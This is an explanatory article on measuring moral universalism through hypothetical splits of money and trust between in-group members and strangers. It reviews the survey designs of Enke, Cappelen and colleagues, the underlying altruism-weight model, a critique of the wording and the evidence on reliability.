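# Measuring moral universalism and communal values across societies

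## What moral universalism and communal values are

Economists use the term "moral universalism" for the extent to which a person treats strangers with the same altruism and trust as members of their own groups. People with communal values believe they owe more to their family, community and nation, and they put moral weight on loyalty, authority and duties within the group. One way to measure the difference is to ask people to imagine they have earned $1,000 and must split all of it between a friend and a random stranger from their own country who has the same standard of living as the friend. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) report the results of their Global Universalism Survey, in which about 64,000 people in 60 countries made hypothetical splits of this kind.

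The universalism score is the percentage of the $1,000 that a person gives to the stranger rather than the friend. Someone who gives each $500 treats them alike and scores 50. Someone who gives the friend $800 favours the friend but still leaves the stranger something, and scores 20. Someone who gives the friend the whole $1,000 shows full in-group favouritism and scores 0. An equal split is not a sign of generosity, because the giver could not keep any of the money. Someone who leaves the stranger nothing may still be kind to strangers when no friend stands to gain.

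An in-group is any group that the person making the choice belongs to, such as a family, a circle of friends, a neighbourhood, a religion or a nation. A stranger is a randomly chosen person at a greater social distance than the in-group member in the same question. Both labels therefore depend on who is being compared. In the survey by Cappelen and colleagues, a random compatriot is the stranger when the other recipient is a friend, but the in-group member when the other recipient could live anywhere in the world.

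### How much someone cares, and how evenly

Each split reflects what economists call altruism weights. An altruism weight is how much a person values someone else's gain compared with an equal gain of their own. A weight of 1 means they value both equally, and a weight of 0 means they place no value on the other person's gain. Below are the weights of three invented people and the splits that result if each divides the money in proportion to their weights.

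| | Weight on a friend | Weight on a stranger | Average weight | Stranger's part of $1,000 | Universalism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | $500 | 50 |
| Tom | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | $500 | 50 |
| Ruth | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | $250 | 25 |

Ines cares a great deal about everyone and Tom cares rather little about anyone, but they get the same score because only the ratio between the two weights affects the split. Ruth is the least universalist of the three, but she values strangers more than Tom does, at 0.3 against his 0.2. If each of them divides $1,000 of their own money with a stranger, using the same proportional rule and giving their own gains a weight of 1, Tom gives away about $167, Ruth about $231 and Ines about $444. Ruth therefore gives the stranger more than Tom does, even though her universalism score is lower.

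Universalism concerns how people spread their altruism, not how altruistic they are. Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2021), in *Moral Universalism*, compare altruism to a budget, which universalists spend more uniformly than other people do. In their splits, the giver can keep nothing, so that the size of the budget plays no part. They treat trust in the same way. Under this definition, even someone who trusts nobody, friends included, is a full universalist in trust.

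If concern for others is a fixed budget, strangers can gain only what friends lose. A score alone doesn't show whether the budget stayed fixed. Suppose Ruth gives her friends a weight of 0.9 and strangers 0.3, and her score then rises from 25 to 50. She may have moved some of her concern from friends to strangers, so that both now weigh 0.6. She may have raised strangers to 0.9 without caring less about her friends. Or she may have lowered her friends to 0.3 without caring more about strangers. Anyone who wants to report such a rise as a moral improvement needs a separate measure of her overall level of concern.

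Data on charitable giving are consistent with the idea that the splits mainly measure where people direct their altruism, not how much of it they have. In 2019 Enke and colleagues surveyed about 6,600 Americans and asked what they had donated over the past twelve months. For each extra dollar or trust point (out of 100) that people gave to strangers in the splits, donations to local religious organisations were 4.9 percent lower and donations to global charities 0.9 percent higher. Total donations were only weakly related to universalism. Universalists gave slightly less, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for characteristics such as age and income. The donations were self-reported, the data come from one country, and the comparison of totals was not preregistered.

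### Older versions of the contrast

Sociologists had a version of the idea long before economists measured it in dollars. In the early 1950s, Talcott Parsons and Edward Shils listed five dilemmas that a person has to settle before a situation has a definite meaning for them, one of which is universalism against particularism. People who apply a universalist standard judge others by a general rule that covers everyone in the same class, while people who apply a particularist standard judge others by how they are connected to them or their group. For example, an employer applies a universalist standard by filling a post through open examination and a particularist one by giving it to a nephew.

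This contrast doesn't concern warmth, and the employer with the examination may be quite a cold person. Parsons and Shils listed the choice between private interests and those of one's group as a separate dilemma, which roughly anticipated the separation between level and spread. But their universalism describes standards and roles, and it is a choice between two alternatives, with no scale on which one person could be somewhat more universalist than another.

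In *The Scope of Cooperation*, the economist Guido Tabellini (2008) distinguishes limited morality, whose norms apply only within a small group of friends or relatives, from generalized morality, whose norms apply towards everyone. In his model, people are located around a circle and randomly paired to play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. They play only once, so neither has a reputation to protect. They may still cooperate because doing so brings a psychological benefit equal to d·e^(−θy), where y is the distance between the two players, d is the benefit at distance zero, and θ is the rate at which the benefit fades with distance. A player cooperates as long as this benefit is larger than the material gain from cheating.

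In a hypothetical example, d is 10 and cheating gains a player 4 whatever the partner does. A player with a θ of 0.5 then cooperates with anyone up to a distance of about 1.8 and cheats everyone beyond it. With a θ of 0.1, the limit is about 9.2. Both players cooperate with close partners, and they differ only in how distant a partner must be before they cheat.

Tabellini calls the players whose benefit fades slowly "good" and the others "bad". Within his model the labels make some sense. Both types start from the same d, so the good type values cooperation more at every distance above zero, and therefore has a higher level as well as a more even spread. Enke and colleagues adapted his declining curve but held the overall level fixed, which means that a person whose concern fades slowly must also begin with less of it for friends. On their version the word "good" loses its footing. There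 is a further difference. Tabellini's players enjoy the act of cooperating, whatever their partner gets out of it, so the fading quantity is not strictly an altruism weight. (In an earlier version of the model, Tabellini (2007) had players bear a psychological cost from cheating, and it was this cost that faded with distance.)

In the model, parents decide which values to pass on and judge their children's future by their own standards, so values change slowly and partly reflect past conditions. Parents also consider the dealings their children are likely to have. Generalized morality therefore spreads when courts enforce bargains between people who are far apart, and declines when enforcement is mostly local or most trade stays within a small community. Tabellini concludes that clan-based societies should develop very different values from societies that rely on an impersonal rule of law.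 This conclusion is deduced from the model's assumptions and has to be tested against data from real societies.

Psychologists came to the subject by studying the content of people's moral views. Jonathan Haidt and his co-workers use questionnaires to measure moral concerns, which they sort into "foundations". They call care and fairness individualizing foundations because these protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity binding foundations because these hold groups together. Loyalty and authority are the core of communal values as defined above. A binding outlook is different from a low universalism score, because a person can hold both sets of concerns strongly, whereas giving a friend more of a fixed sum leaves less for a stranger. A strong concern for care also doesn't show whom a person cares about. Ruth might well endorse every questionnaire item about compassion while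 thinking of her friends.

### Whether distance ought to matter

The measure touches on a moral disagreement that no survey can resolve. Impartialists hold that distance in itself is no reason to care less about someone. Peter Singer, probably the best known of them, uses the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. He argues that a passer-by ought to wade in even if it ruins their clothes, and that if the price of those clothes would save a child on another continent, distance is no excuse for keeping the money. Cappelen and colleagues open their article with two quotations. The first, from Singer's book *The Expanding Circle* (1981), describes altruism as having widened from family and tribe to nation and race, to the point where people begin to see that "our obligations extend to all human beings". The second is a 2016 remark by Theresa May, then the British prime minister, that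 someone who claims to be a citizen of the world is "a citizen of nowhere".

Defenders of special obligations can appeal to cooperation or to friendship. The philosopher John Rawls, as Cappelen and colleagues read him, held that people who cooperate under fair institutions come to have obligations towards one another that they do not have towards foreigners. These obligations arise from the shared undertaking and do not require affection. Many people would also say that someone who gives a friend's interests no more weight than a stranger's has not understood what a friend is.

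Communitarians, who hold that people owe much of who they are to their communities, also argue that universalism leaves people isolated. Enke and colleagues cite Michael Sandel and Amitai Etzioni for this view, and their survey gives it some support. Americans with higher universalism scores reported fewer friends and acquaintances, met their friends less often and felt lonelier, though they gave and received help about as often as others. The data cannot show whether universalism causes isolation or the reverse, since people with few friends may have less reason to favour them. An impartialist could also accept the finding and reply that some loneliness is justified if distant people are better off.

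Impartialists and people who believe in special obligations need not disagree about everyday favouritism. An impartialist can allow parents to put their own children first on practical grounds, since parents know what their children need and children fare better when somebody in particular is responsible for them. The split removes most of those grounds, because the money reaches both recipients equally well and neither is poorer than the other. It therefore mainly tests whether friendship is itself a reason to give more. Someone who agrees with Singer would find it hard to justify any answer but $500, while someone who believes in special obligations has a principled reason to give the friend more. A high score is therefore not by definition a better one. Enke and colleagues likewise say that universalists are no more or less moral than others, but differ in whom they help.

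A low score does not show contempt for strangers either. Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, use "moral universalism" differently, to mean the view that all human beings have equal moral status whatever their relation to the person judging them. They separate this from impartialism, which rules out special obligations. On their account, a universalist can consistently believe that every human being has a right and even a duty to favour their own family to some extent. Someone who believes this may give a sister $800 and a stranger $200 while still regarding them as having equal moral status.

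Blunden and Lane also defend universalist norms, but without relying on Singer's pond example. They argue that these norms help large anonymous societies cooperate, and work best when people hold them for their own sake rather than for the benefits. They concede that size alone does not produce such norms, since tight kinship rules can also hold large groups together by prescribing cooperation with kin and coldness or hostility to outsiders. Their argument applies to societies where strangers constantly have to deal with one another, which includes most societies today. It supports equal standing and a baseline of fair treatment, but does not clearly require anyone to split $1,000 evenly between a stranger and a friend.

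Philosophers use "universalism" in another sense in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any of them are true. A universalist in this sense holds that at least some moral truths apply to everyone, whatever their culture, and a relativist denies this. Universalism of this kind does not imply any particular way of dividing money. "Everybody, everywhere, ought to put their family first" is a universalist claim in metaethics, but someone who followed it strictly would score 0 when the other recipient is a relative. A relativist raised among impartialists might score 50.

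## Wording a task that splits money between an in-group member and a stranger

The designer of a split task has to choose the two recipients, decide whether respondents may keep any of the money, and tell them what to assume about the recipients' circumstances. For their 2019 survey of Americans, Enke and colleagues designed an instrument with 16 splits of a hypothetical $100 and 16 matching questions about trust. Later surveys, including the global one, adapted it.

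### Choosing the recipients

A split can only measure favouritism if one recipient is closer to the respondent than the other, and there is no objective scale of social distance. Enke and colleagues therefore relied on a few weak assumptions. They assumed that a member of the respondent's own group is closer than a random person from the same country or from the whole world, and that a random compatriot is closer than a random person from anywhere. They made no assumption about whether an American Christian is closer to a random American or to a Christian in Kenya, and none of their questions involves splitting money between those two. That leaves three kinds of comparison.

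| Component | Closer recipient | More distant recipient | Number of splits | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | Group member in the US | Random person in the US | 10 | Extended family, friends of family, neighbours, colleagues, fellow members of an organisation; people of the same age, race or ethnicity, religious beliefs, political views or hobbies |
| Foreign | Random person in the US | Random person anywhere | 1 | None |
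| Global | Group member anywhere | Random person anywhere | 5 | People with the same language, religious beliefs, race or ethnicity, values or occupation |

Researchers who pick the groups themselves can tilt the result, for example by including only groups they expect people to favour. To avoid this, Enke and colleagues consulted 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They showed 200 of them 27 domestic groups in two lists, one of groups whose members people deal with directly, such as neighbours, and one of groups whose members share a trait, such as a religion. The workers picked the five groups from each list that they thought people identify with most. The other 200 workers did the same with a list of 15 global groups. The survey used the most popular choices from each list.

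The researchers left out close family and close friends because respondents in a pilot hardly differed in how they treated them, so these questions would have revealed little about differences between people. As a result, the score omits the ties that many people care about most. Cappelen and colleagues included family and friends in their global survey, so average scores from the two surveys are not directly comparable.

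The choice of groups mattered little for ranking people when scores were averaged over several groups. Another 300 workers split money for 40 groups, and Enke and colleagues computed scores from 2,500 random selections of ten domestic and five global groups. The correlation between these scores and the original one averaged 0.93 and never fell below 0.85, partly because a random selection could include groups from the original set. When only groups that the original had left out were used, the correlation was still 0.89 for domestic groups and 0.84 for global ones. Answers about any two individual domestic groups agreed much less, with an average correlation of 0.29, so the choice of group matters more in a task that asks a single question.

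Respondents answered on sliders, with five groups to a screen. The order of the groups and the side of the screen on which they appeared were random. A hurried respondent who leaves every slider in the middle gets a score of 50 and looks like a perfect universalist. The survey company replaced everyone who finished in under 400 seconds or failed either of two attention checks.

### The bystander rule and the instructions

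Respondents could not keep any of the $100, so this is a bystander version of a split task, in which favouring the group costs them nothing. In a stake version, respondents may keep some of the money, so giving it away costs them. Most earlier experiments on favouritism used a stake version called the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum between themselves and somebody else. Enke and colleagues say that game measures "me vs. you", whereas they wanted to measure "us vs. them".

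The difference can change how two people compare. Ruth, from the previous section, has altruism weights of 0.9 for a friend and 0.3 for a stranger. Paul, an invented man, has weights of 0.3 and 0.1. Both value a friend's gain three times as much as a stranger's, so in a bystander version both give the friend $75 of the $100. Suppose each instead plays two dictator games, one with a friend and one with a stranger, again with a weight of 1 on their own gains. Ruth gives the friend about $47 and the stranger about $23, a gap of $24. Paul gives about $23 and $9, a gap of $14. A researcher who measured favouritism by the gap would call Paul more universalist, but his gap is smaller only because he keeps more for himself. A bystander version avoids this mistake, but it cannot show whether Ruth would give up anything of her own to help her group.

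Respondents also had to assume that both recipients were equally well off. Otherwise, someone with rich neighbours might give more to the stranger because the stranger is probably poorer. Respondents were also told that neither recipient would find out who had sent the money. Without that instruction, someone might give generously to a cousin to gain a future favour or avoid a family quarrel. These instructions address need and reciprocity, but not social norms. Someone may give a cousin $75 because people are supposed to help their cousins, and Enke and colleagues acknowledge that such norms could contribute to the answers.

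In the trust questions, respondents divided 100 "trust points" between the same 16 pairs of people. Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (*Moral Universalism and the Structure of Ideology*, 2022) put the same 32 questions to about 11,000 people in Australia, France, Germany, Sweden and the United States. They told respondents to use the trust points to show how much they trusted each person to "not cheat on you or take advantage of you". The trust questions are meant to capture beliefs about how others behave, separately from how much respondents care about them.

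Trust points have no value outside the survey, so these questions are less precise than the money splits. Enke and colleagues considered more structured alternatives. In the standard trust game, a player sends money to a partner who may return some of it, but the amount sent also depends on the player's altruism and dislike of inequality. Asking people to predict how much others would cheat in a game would have been more exact but would have taken much longer to explain. The researchers accepted the vaguer question because respondents understood it easily.

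### From 32 answers to one score

The universalism score for altruism is the simple average of three numbers: the mean of the ten domestic answers, the mean of the five global answers, and the single foreign answer. The trust score is calculated the same way, and the composite measure is the average of the altruism and trust scores. A composite above 50 means that the respondent favoured the more distant recipient on average, which few people did.

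This procedure gives the single foreign question a third of the weight in the altruism score, as much as all ten domestic questions together. Suppose a respondent gives the more distant person $40 in all ten domestic and all five global splits, but $10 in the foreign one. Their score is (40 + 40 + 10) / 3 = 30, whereas a simple average of all 16 answers would be about 38. In the American data, the altruism score correlated 0.80 with the foreign answer alone and 0.77 with the average of the ten domestic answers. Researchers using the instrument should therefore word the foreign question with particular care and consider reporting the three components separately.

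For surveys with little time, Enke and colleagues propose a short module of three splits:

1. between a member of one of the respondent's past or current organisations, such as a church or a club, and a random person in the US;
2. between a random person in the US and a random person anywhere in the world;
3. between someone anywhere who speaks the respondent's language and a random person anywhere.

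The short module for trust uses the same pairs, except that someone of the same race or ethnicity replaces the person with the same language. Scores from the short modules correlated with those from the full measures at 0.94 for altruism and 0.93 for trust. The researchers tried all 50 combinations of one domestic, one foreign and one global question, and the lowest correlation was 0.86.

Those figures overstate how closely the short module matches the full survey. The researchers calculated the short scores from people who had answered the whole survey, not the three questions alone, so the same three answers count on both sides of the comparison. The foreign question makes up exactly a third of both the short and full scores. The short module is probably adequate for ranking respondents from more to less universalist, which is the use its designers recommend. They warn against using it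 to estimate a population's average universalism, because that figure depends on which groups the questions name.

### What a split implies about altruism weights

The examples so far have supposed that people divide money in proportion to their altruism weights. Cappelen and colleagues derive this rule from a simple model of what the respondent wants. Let a be the weight on the in-group member, b the weight on the stranger, and x the fraction of the money that the in-group member receives. The model values money logarithmically, so that each extra dollar is worth less the more a person already has. The respondent then chooses x to make the following sum as large as possible:

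a·ln(x) + b·ln(1 − x)

Moving a little more money to the in-group member adds value at the rate a/x and takes it from the stranger at the rate b/(1 − x). The best split is the one at which these rates are equal, since otherwise the respondent could do better by moving some money one way or the other. Setting a/x = b/(1 − x) and solving for x gives

x = a / (a + b)

If a is the in-group member's weight and b is the stranger's, the in-group member's share is a / (a + b) and the universalism score is 100·b / (a + b).

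With weights of 3 and 1, the respondent gives the in-group member 3/4 of the money. At $50 each, one more dollar is worth 3/50 = 0.06 if it goes to the in-group member and 1/50 = 0.02 if it goes to the stranger, so the respondent shifts money to the in-group member. They stop at $75 for the in-group member and $25 for the stranger, where one more dollar is worth 0.04 either way.

The split depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. With logarithmic utility, the value of one more dollar halves when the amount doubles. If it fell to a quarter instead, someone with weights of 3 and 1 would give the in-group member about $63. If it fell only to about 71 percent, they would give $90, and if it did not fall at all, they would give the full $100. Equal weights produce an equal split in all of these cases except the last, where every split is equally good, so a score of 50 is a fairly safe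 sign of equal weights. A score of 25 shows favouritism, but it implies a ratio of three to one only if utility is logarithmic.

The formula also leaves out the money the recipients already have. If each has $50 and the respondent takes this into account, someone with weights of 3 and 1 would give the in-group member all $100, leaving the recipients with $150 and $50, again a ratio of three to one. Most people have far more than $50. If both recipients had $3,000, a respondent with weights of just 1.1 and 1 would still give everything to the in-group member. People who split the money $60 to $40 are presumably thinking only about the gift, not about anyone's total income.

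Actual answers fit the formula only roughly. In the global survey, 50 percent of all decisions were exact halves, and 15 percent gave everything to the closer person. Read literally, the formula implies that people who gave everything to the closer person placed no weight on the stranger, but some of them may have been thinking about total incomes or following a rule such as "family first". Exact halves may also reflect a habit of dividing things equally. When Enke and colleagues asked Americans to split money between two random compatriots, nearly 70 percent chose equal shares, although each extra dollar for one person would have cost the other only 50 cents. In the group questions, where equal shares did not reduce the total, only 27 percent of decisions were equal. Halving is evidently common when nothing separates the recipients, but respondents did not do it automatically when one recipient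 belonged to their group.

This reasoning does not apply to the trust points. Nobody consumes them, so we cannot derive a best split from the weights. A 75 to 25 split shows whom a respondent trusts more, but we have no similar reason to conclude that they trust that person three times as much.

### Five objections to the wording

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026) argue in their February working paper, *How to properly measure moral universalism*, that the instructions do not remove economic considerations as intended. According to the published article, respondents were to assume that both recipients were "equally rich", but the on-screen instruction was to assume that they had "the same income". Four of the working paper's objections follow from this discrepancy and mainly affect the foreign question.

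Purchasing power is the most obvious problem. The same number of dollars buys much more in Ethiopia than in the United States, so a foreigner with an American's income may live better than the American, and a $50 gift buys them more. Respondents who want both people to benefit equally might therefore give the American more, and would look less universalist than they are. This is plausible, but the effect depends on how respondents reason, since someone who wants each dollar to buy as much as possible would send more to the foreigner. Under the logarithmic formula, prices make no difference, because dividing an amount by a price level only subtracts a constant from its logarithm.

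Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne also suspect that the income instruction changes whom people imagine. Very few Ugandans earn as much as an average American, so respondents told to assume equal incomes may picture someone from France or Canada, who is less distant than the researchers intended. The paper presents this as another reason to doubt the evidence for limited universalism. But people should give more to a stranger who feels closer, so it seems that true universalism would be even lower than the score.

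Equal income does not mean equal wealth either. One household on a modest income may own land, while another on the same income is deep in debt. Respondents who consider such differences could give more to either recipient. Finally, two people with the same income and wealth can have very different positions in their own societies. An income of $20,000 puts someone near the bottom in the United States and near the top in Uganda, so a respondent might favour the American as worse off by local standards.

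There is some evidence against such economic confounds in the domestic questions. If people ignored the instruction and sent money to whoever they thought was poorer, richer respondents would look more universalist, because their friends and neighbours also tend to be rich. Enke and colleagues found the opposite. This does not rule out a smaller effect in the expected direction, and it has little bearing on the comparison between compatriots and foreigners.

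### When the stranger probably belongs to the group

The fifth objection is that some in-groups are so large that the random stranger is likely to belong to them. About 70 percent of Americans are Christian, so a Christian respondent who splits $100 between a fellow Christian and a random American has about a 70 percent chance of splitting it between two Christians.

The weight formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose the respondent gives Christians a weight of 3 and everyone else a weight of 1. The random American has an expected weight of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4, and so receives 2.4 / (3 + 2.4), or 44 percent of the money. A stranger who was certain not to be Christian would receive 25 percent. The score therefore leaves out most of the respondent's favouritism when the stranger might be Christian.

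| Share of the population in the in-group | Stranger's expected weight | Stranger's share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 25% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 29% |
| 30% | 1.6 | 35% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 40% |
| 70% | 2.4 | 44% |
| 90% | 2.8 | 48% |

Dilution is a problem mainly because it affects respondents unequally. A respondent with the same weights of 3 and 1, but whose religion is shared by 2 percent of the population, gives the stranger about 26 percent, compared with the Christian's 44 percent, although both favour their own group to the same degree. Comparisons between majorities and minorities, or between a country with one dominant religion and a country with many, could therefore be misleading. Dilution affects the foreign question less in most places, as Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne note, but in China or India a random person from anywhere in the world has a fair chance of being a compatriot.

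This holds only if respondents think about probabilities. Many may read "a random person" as "someone who isn't one of us", in which case nothing is diluted. A Christian who thought about probabilities and placed no weight on non-Christians would still give the random American 2.1 / 5.1, or 41 percent. Christians who give less than that are either not doing the calculation or wish non-Christians harm, and the first is surely more common. Counting these answers would show roughly how many respondents the objection cannot apply to. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne do not count them, and their paper contains no new data.

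### The revised wording

For the foreign question, Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne propose that respondents split "the equivalent of $100 in real purchasing power". Respondents would assume that both people have the same standard of living in their own countries, with comparable purchasing power and similar social standing. They keep the promise of anonymity. In the domestic questions, the stranger would be a random person in the United States who "is not part of that particular social group".

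The global survey by Cappelen and colleagues had already partly addressed these objections by telling respondents to assume that the two people "have the same standard of living", a difference that the critique does not mention. The table below checks this wording against the five objections.

| Objection | Likely effect on the universalism score | Met by "same standard of living"? |
|---|---|---|
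| Purchasing power | Lower, if respondents try to equalise what the money buys | Partly: living standards are equal, but the gift still buys more where prices are low |
| Imagined foreign recipient | Higher | No |
| Wealth | Either way | Largely |
| Social standing | Lower | No |
| Large in-groups | Higher | No |

The global survey also scaled the $1,000 to each country's national income. This makes the sum comparable for respondents in Kenya and Norway, but within one respondent's split, the same amount may still be worth more to one recipient than to the other.

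The proposed wording also has problems. As the example of the $20,000 income shows, someone in Uganda with an average American's purchasing power does not have an average American's social standing. Respondents who take both conditions seriously will have to imagine a foreigner from another rich country, so the problem of the imagined recipient returns. A researcher may have to choose between equal living standards and equal social standing. The change to the domestic questions removes dilution completely, but the new version would measure how people treat outsiders, which isn't quite the same as how they treat people in general. "A person who is not a Christian" draws attention to a group boundary in a way that "a random person" does not, and some respondents may react to that boundary.

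Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne do not show that their wording would change any result, and they say the question is open. Some of the problems they identify would raise scores and others would lower them, so the net effect is hard to predict. An inexpensive experiment would answer the question by randomly assigning half of the respondents to each wording.

A study from France shows that changing the scenario can change answers even when the recipients stay the same. Athias and Ventelou (2026), in *The Heart Has Reasons That Reason Cannot Understand*, asked French nationals to split €40 between a fellow national and a stranger, both living in France. Respondents split the money first as their own gift, then as French state money, and then as state money for healthcare. The stranger received about 10 percent less when the money was the state's, and about 4 percent less when it had to pay for healthcare.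 Every respondent answered in the same order, so part of the drop may come from repetition. Switching to state money is also a bigger change than a new phrase about living standards, because it brings in opinions about what governments owe to citizens. The three answers still correlated at around 0.7, so respondents who gave the stranger more in one scenario usually did so in the others. Comparing averages across differently worded tasks is therefore riskier than comparing how people rank within each task.

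## Checking that the splits measure a stable trait

Ranking people by their splits is useful only if the ranking reflects something lasting about them. It might instead depend on the money being imaginary, people's mood that day, which groups the questions name, or a wish to look good.

### Hypothetical and paid choices

People may split imaginary money more evenly than real money. To test this, Enke and colleagues asked 303 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to make the same splits twice, a week apart. One round was hypothetical. In the other, the workers knew the researchers would pay out the choices of 2.5 percent of participants. The paid round needed real recipients, so the researchers used only five groups they could find among other workers: people who shared the respondent's hobbies, generation, race or ethnicity, political views or religion. Among the 273 workers who completed both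 rounds, average hypothetical and average paid choices correlated at 0.50 after a correction for measurement error.

Even paid choices change from one week to the next. Another 79 workers completed the paid round twice, and their two sets of choices correlated at 0.45 after the same correction. We can't expect hypothetical choices to predict paid ones much better than that, so the benchmark for the correlation above is 0.45 rather than 1.

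The correction is needed because careless answers make two scores look less related than the tendencies behind them. In the simplest case,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of the variation in each score that are not error. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both shares are 0.7, the observed correlation is only 0.56. To estimate how much error there is, the researchers compute two scores for each person from different groups. In the US survey, one score used the groups that happened to appear first on the screen and the other used those that appeared last. The method assumes that errors in one half are unrelated to errors in the other, so it treats only what the halves have in common as real. In that survey the halves correlated at 0.80, which suggests that an average over many groups contains fairly little random error.

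Enke and colleagues conclude that hypothetical splits are as good a measure as paid ones. The two figures are consistent with that, but 79 people is a small sample. If these were ordinary correlations, the 95 percent ranges would be about 0.41 to 0.58 between hypothetical and paid choices and 0.25 to 0.61 between repeated paid choices, and the correction makes both less certain. Hypothetical splits could be noticeably worse than paid ones, and the difference might not show up in this experiment.

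The experiment is weaker evidence that the trait is stable. A correlation of 0.45 means that, even after the correction, one week's paid choices account for only about a fifth of the variation in the next week's. The correction removes errors that differ between the two halves of one sitting, but not the effect of a mood that shifts every answer that day. The five groups also left out family and neighbours, and attitudes to family and neighbours may change less. Anyone who wants to classify individuals, and not just compare large groups, should probably measure each person more than once.

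The researchers checked the trust points differently. They asked 300 workers to imagine another participant who draws a card numbered from 0 to 200, keeps that many dollars out of $200, and passes on the rest. Only this participant sees the card, so they can lie about it. The workers predicted how much a random compatriot and a member of their own group would each cheat them if the card showed 100. These predictions correlated with the trust points at 0.60, or 0.75 after correction. People who give a group more trust points evidently expect its members to cheat less. But no money was at stake, and the check compares one stated belief with another.

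### How much depends on the person

Someone's average score could hide unrelated loyalties. One person might favour only neighbours, and another only people of the same religion. To see how common this is, Enke and colleagues pooled all 210,912 answers from the 6,591 Americans in their survey, 32 from each, and calculated how much of the variation each of the following sources explained.

| Source | What it captures | Share of the variation |
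|---|---|---|
| The person | Some people give strangers more, whichever group is involved | 31% |
| The in-group | People in general favour some groups more than others | 8% |
| The pairing of person and in-group | A person favours a particular group more or less than the two sources above would predict | 36% |
| Left over | The same person treats the same group differently in dollars and in trust points | 24% |

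Enke and colleagues see this as support for a reasonably general trait, since the person explains about four times as much variation as the group. But that comparison leaves out the pairing of person and group, which explains the most, so people's particular loyalties would seem to matter more than any general tendency.

The 36 percent is too high, though, because it rests on only two answers per pairing. Suppose someone moves the slider at random and gives the stranger 20 dollars and then 40 trust points. The average for that pairing is 30, which is fairly close to both answers, so the pairing appears to explain them even though they were random. With two random answers per pairing, the averages account for about half of the random variation. If the 24 percent left over is random, roughly another 24 points of the 36 are noise too, and real attitudes to particular groups account for only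 about 12. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the leftover variation isn't random but comes from people who are generally more even-handed with money than with trust, or the reverse. The person's 31 percent is hardly affected, since each person gave 32 answers.

By this rough estimate, the general tendency is at least as important as the particular loyalties, and the case for a trait is stronger than the published percentages suggest. The correlations between the 32 answers are also all positive, which further supports a trait. But the general tendency explains less than a third of the variation, so it predicts any single answer poorly.

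Enke and colleagues also argue that the pairing would explain nothing if respondents had ignored the groups and given one habitual answer. This goes too far, since random variation around a habitual answer would also produce a sizeable percentage. Their data on response times are more persuasive. Hurried respondents did not score higher, and the correlation between response time and score was −0.006.

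Respondents can answer consistently without understanding the question as the researchers intended. If Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne are right that many respondents think about purchasing power or the size of their own group, those respondents may do so every time they answer.

### Altruism and trust

In the US survey, people who were more generous to strangers also tended to trust them more. Altruism and trust scores correlated at 0.56, or 0.82 after correcting for measurement error. The raw correlation is too low for a researcher to use one score in place of the other. The corrected correlation estimates how closely the tendencies behind the scores are related. It may overstate the link, because the correction treats anything the two halves do not share as error, including real attitudes to particular groups. The correction also does not remove the effect of any habit that affects all the sliders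 alike.

Enke and colleagues think both scores reflect the same underlying psychology. They also raise the possibility that people give more to those they consider trustworthy. Some respondents may also have adjusted their beliefs about who is trustworthy to justify their loyalties, since the great majority rated their own groups as more trustworthy than the average resident, which cannot be true on average.

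### What the score predicted among Americans

Age and religiosity correlated most strongly with the combined score for altruism and trust, at −0.21 and −0.20. When Enke and colleagues held other characteristics constant, people scored about 1.1 points lower for each additional ten years of age and about 2.1 points lower for each standard deviation of religiosity. Men, white people and richer people also scored lower, but by no more than about a point. People in rural areas and people who did worse on a short reasoning test scored lower too, but these differences were no longer statistically significant with the other characteristics held constant. All eight characteristics together, including college education, explained only 8 percent of the variation. A single survey can't separate the effect of growing older from that of belonging to an earlier generation.

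If the score measures a real disposition, it should also predict how people choose between near and distant options. The table shows the difference in each outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a score ten points higher, which is about one standard deviation. The estimates control for age, gender, race, reasoning skills, income and wealth, college education, urban residence and religiosity.

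| Self-reported outcome | Without controls | With all controls |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to local religious organisations | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| Donations to other local causes | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Donations to global charities | +0.04 | +0.10 |
| US share of the stocks they own | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| US share of a hypothetical investment | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Number of friends | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Fulfilling social life, as opposed to loneliness | −0.09 | −0.03 |

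The link with local religious donations is strong without the controls but almost disappears with them. Religious people have a congregation to give to and also score lower on universalism, so religiosity may explain most of the link. Enke and colleagues warn against taking the controlled estimates as the true ones, because religion might make people less universalist, which in turn leads them to give locally. In that case, controlling for religion removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The link with global charities is easier to interpret because it becomes stronger with the controls.

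Investment is a more demanding test, because favouring domestic firms has no obvious connection with kindness. Investors usually hold more domestic stock than risk and return would justify, which economists call home bias. Universalists showed less of it in a hypothetical choice between an American and a foreign manufacturer, and also among the roughly 2,900 respondents who reported owning stocks. Adding the controls barely changed these links. Universalists were also more willing to advise a child to attend a distant, slightly higher-ranked college over a local one, but a score ten points higher went with a difference of only 0.11 on a 0-to-10 scale.

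These outcomes are all self-reported, and the links are correlations. A person who enjoys travelling might buy foreign stocks, recommend the distant college and feel at ease with strangers, without universalism causing any of it. Respondents might also have guessed the survey's purpose and tried to appear consistent. To check this, the researchers had a tenth of the sample report their behaviour before seeing any splits, and the results were almost identical. The links are weak, but most are in the direction a real disposition would produce.

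### Behaviour in games

The same survey included a hypothetical $100 dictator game with a random American as the recipient. People with higher altruism scores gave more, with a correlation of 0.31. We should expect this if concern for others is a fixed budget, but people who care more about everyone would also give more, so the result doesn't show that the score is independent of overall altruism. A second game with a friend as the recipient would help to separate these explanations. The trust score was almost unrelated to how much people said they trusted a random American (a correlation of 0.09), so it should not be used as a measure of trust in strangers.

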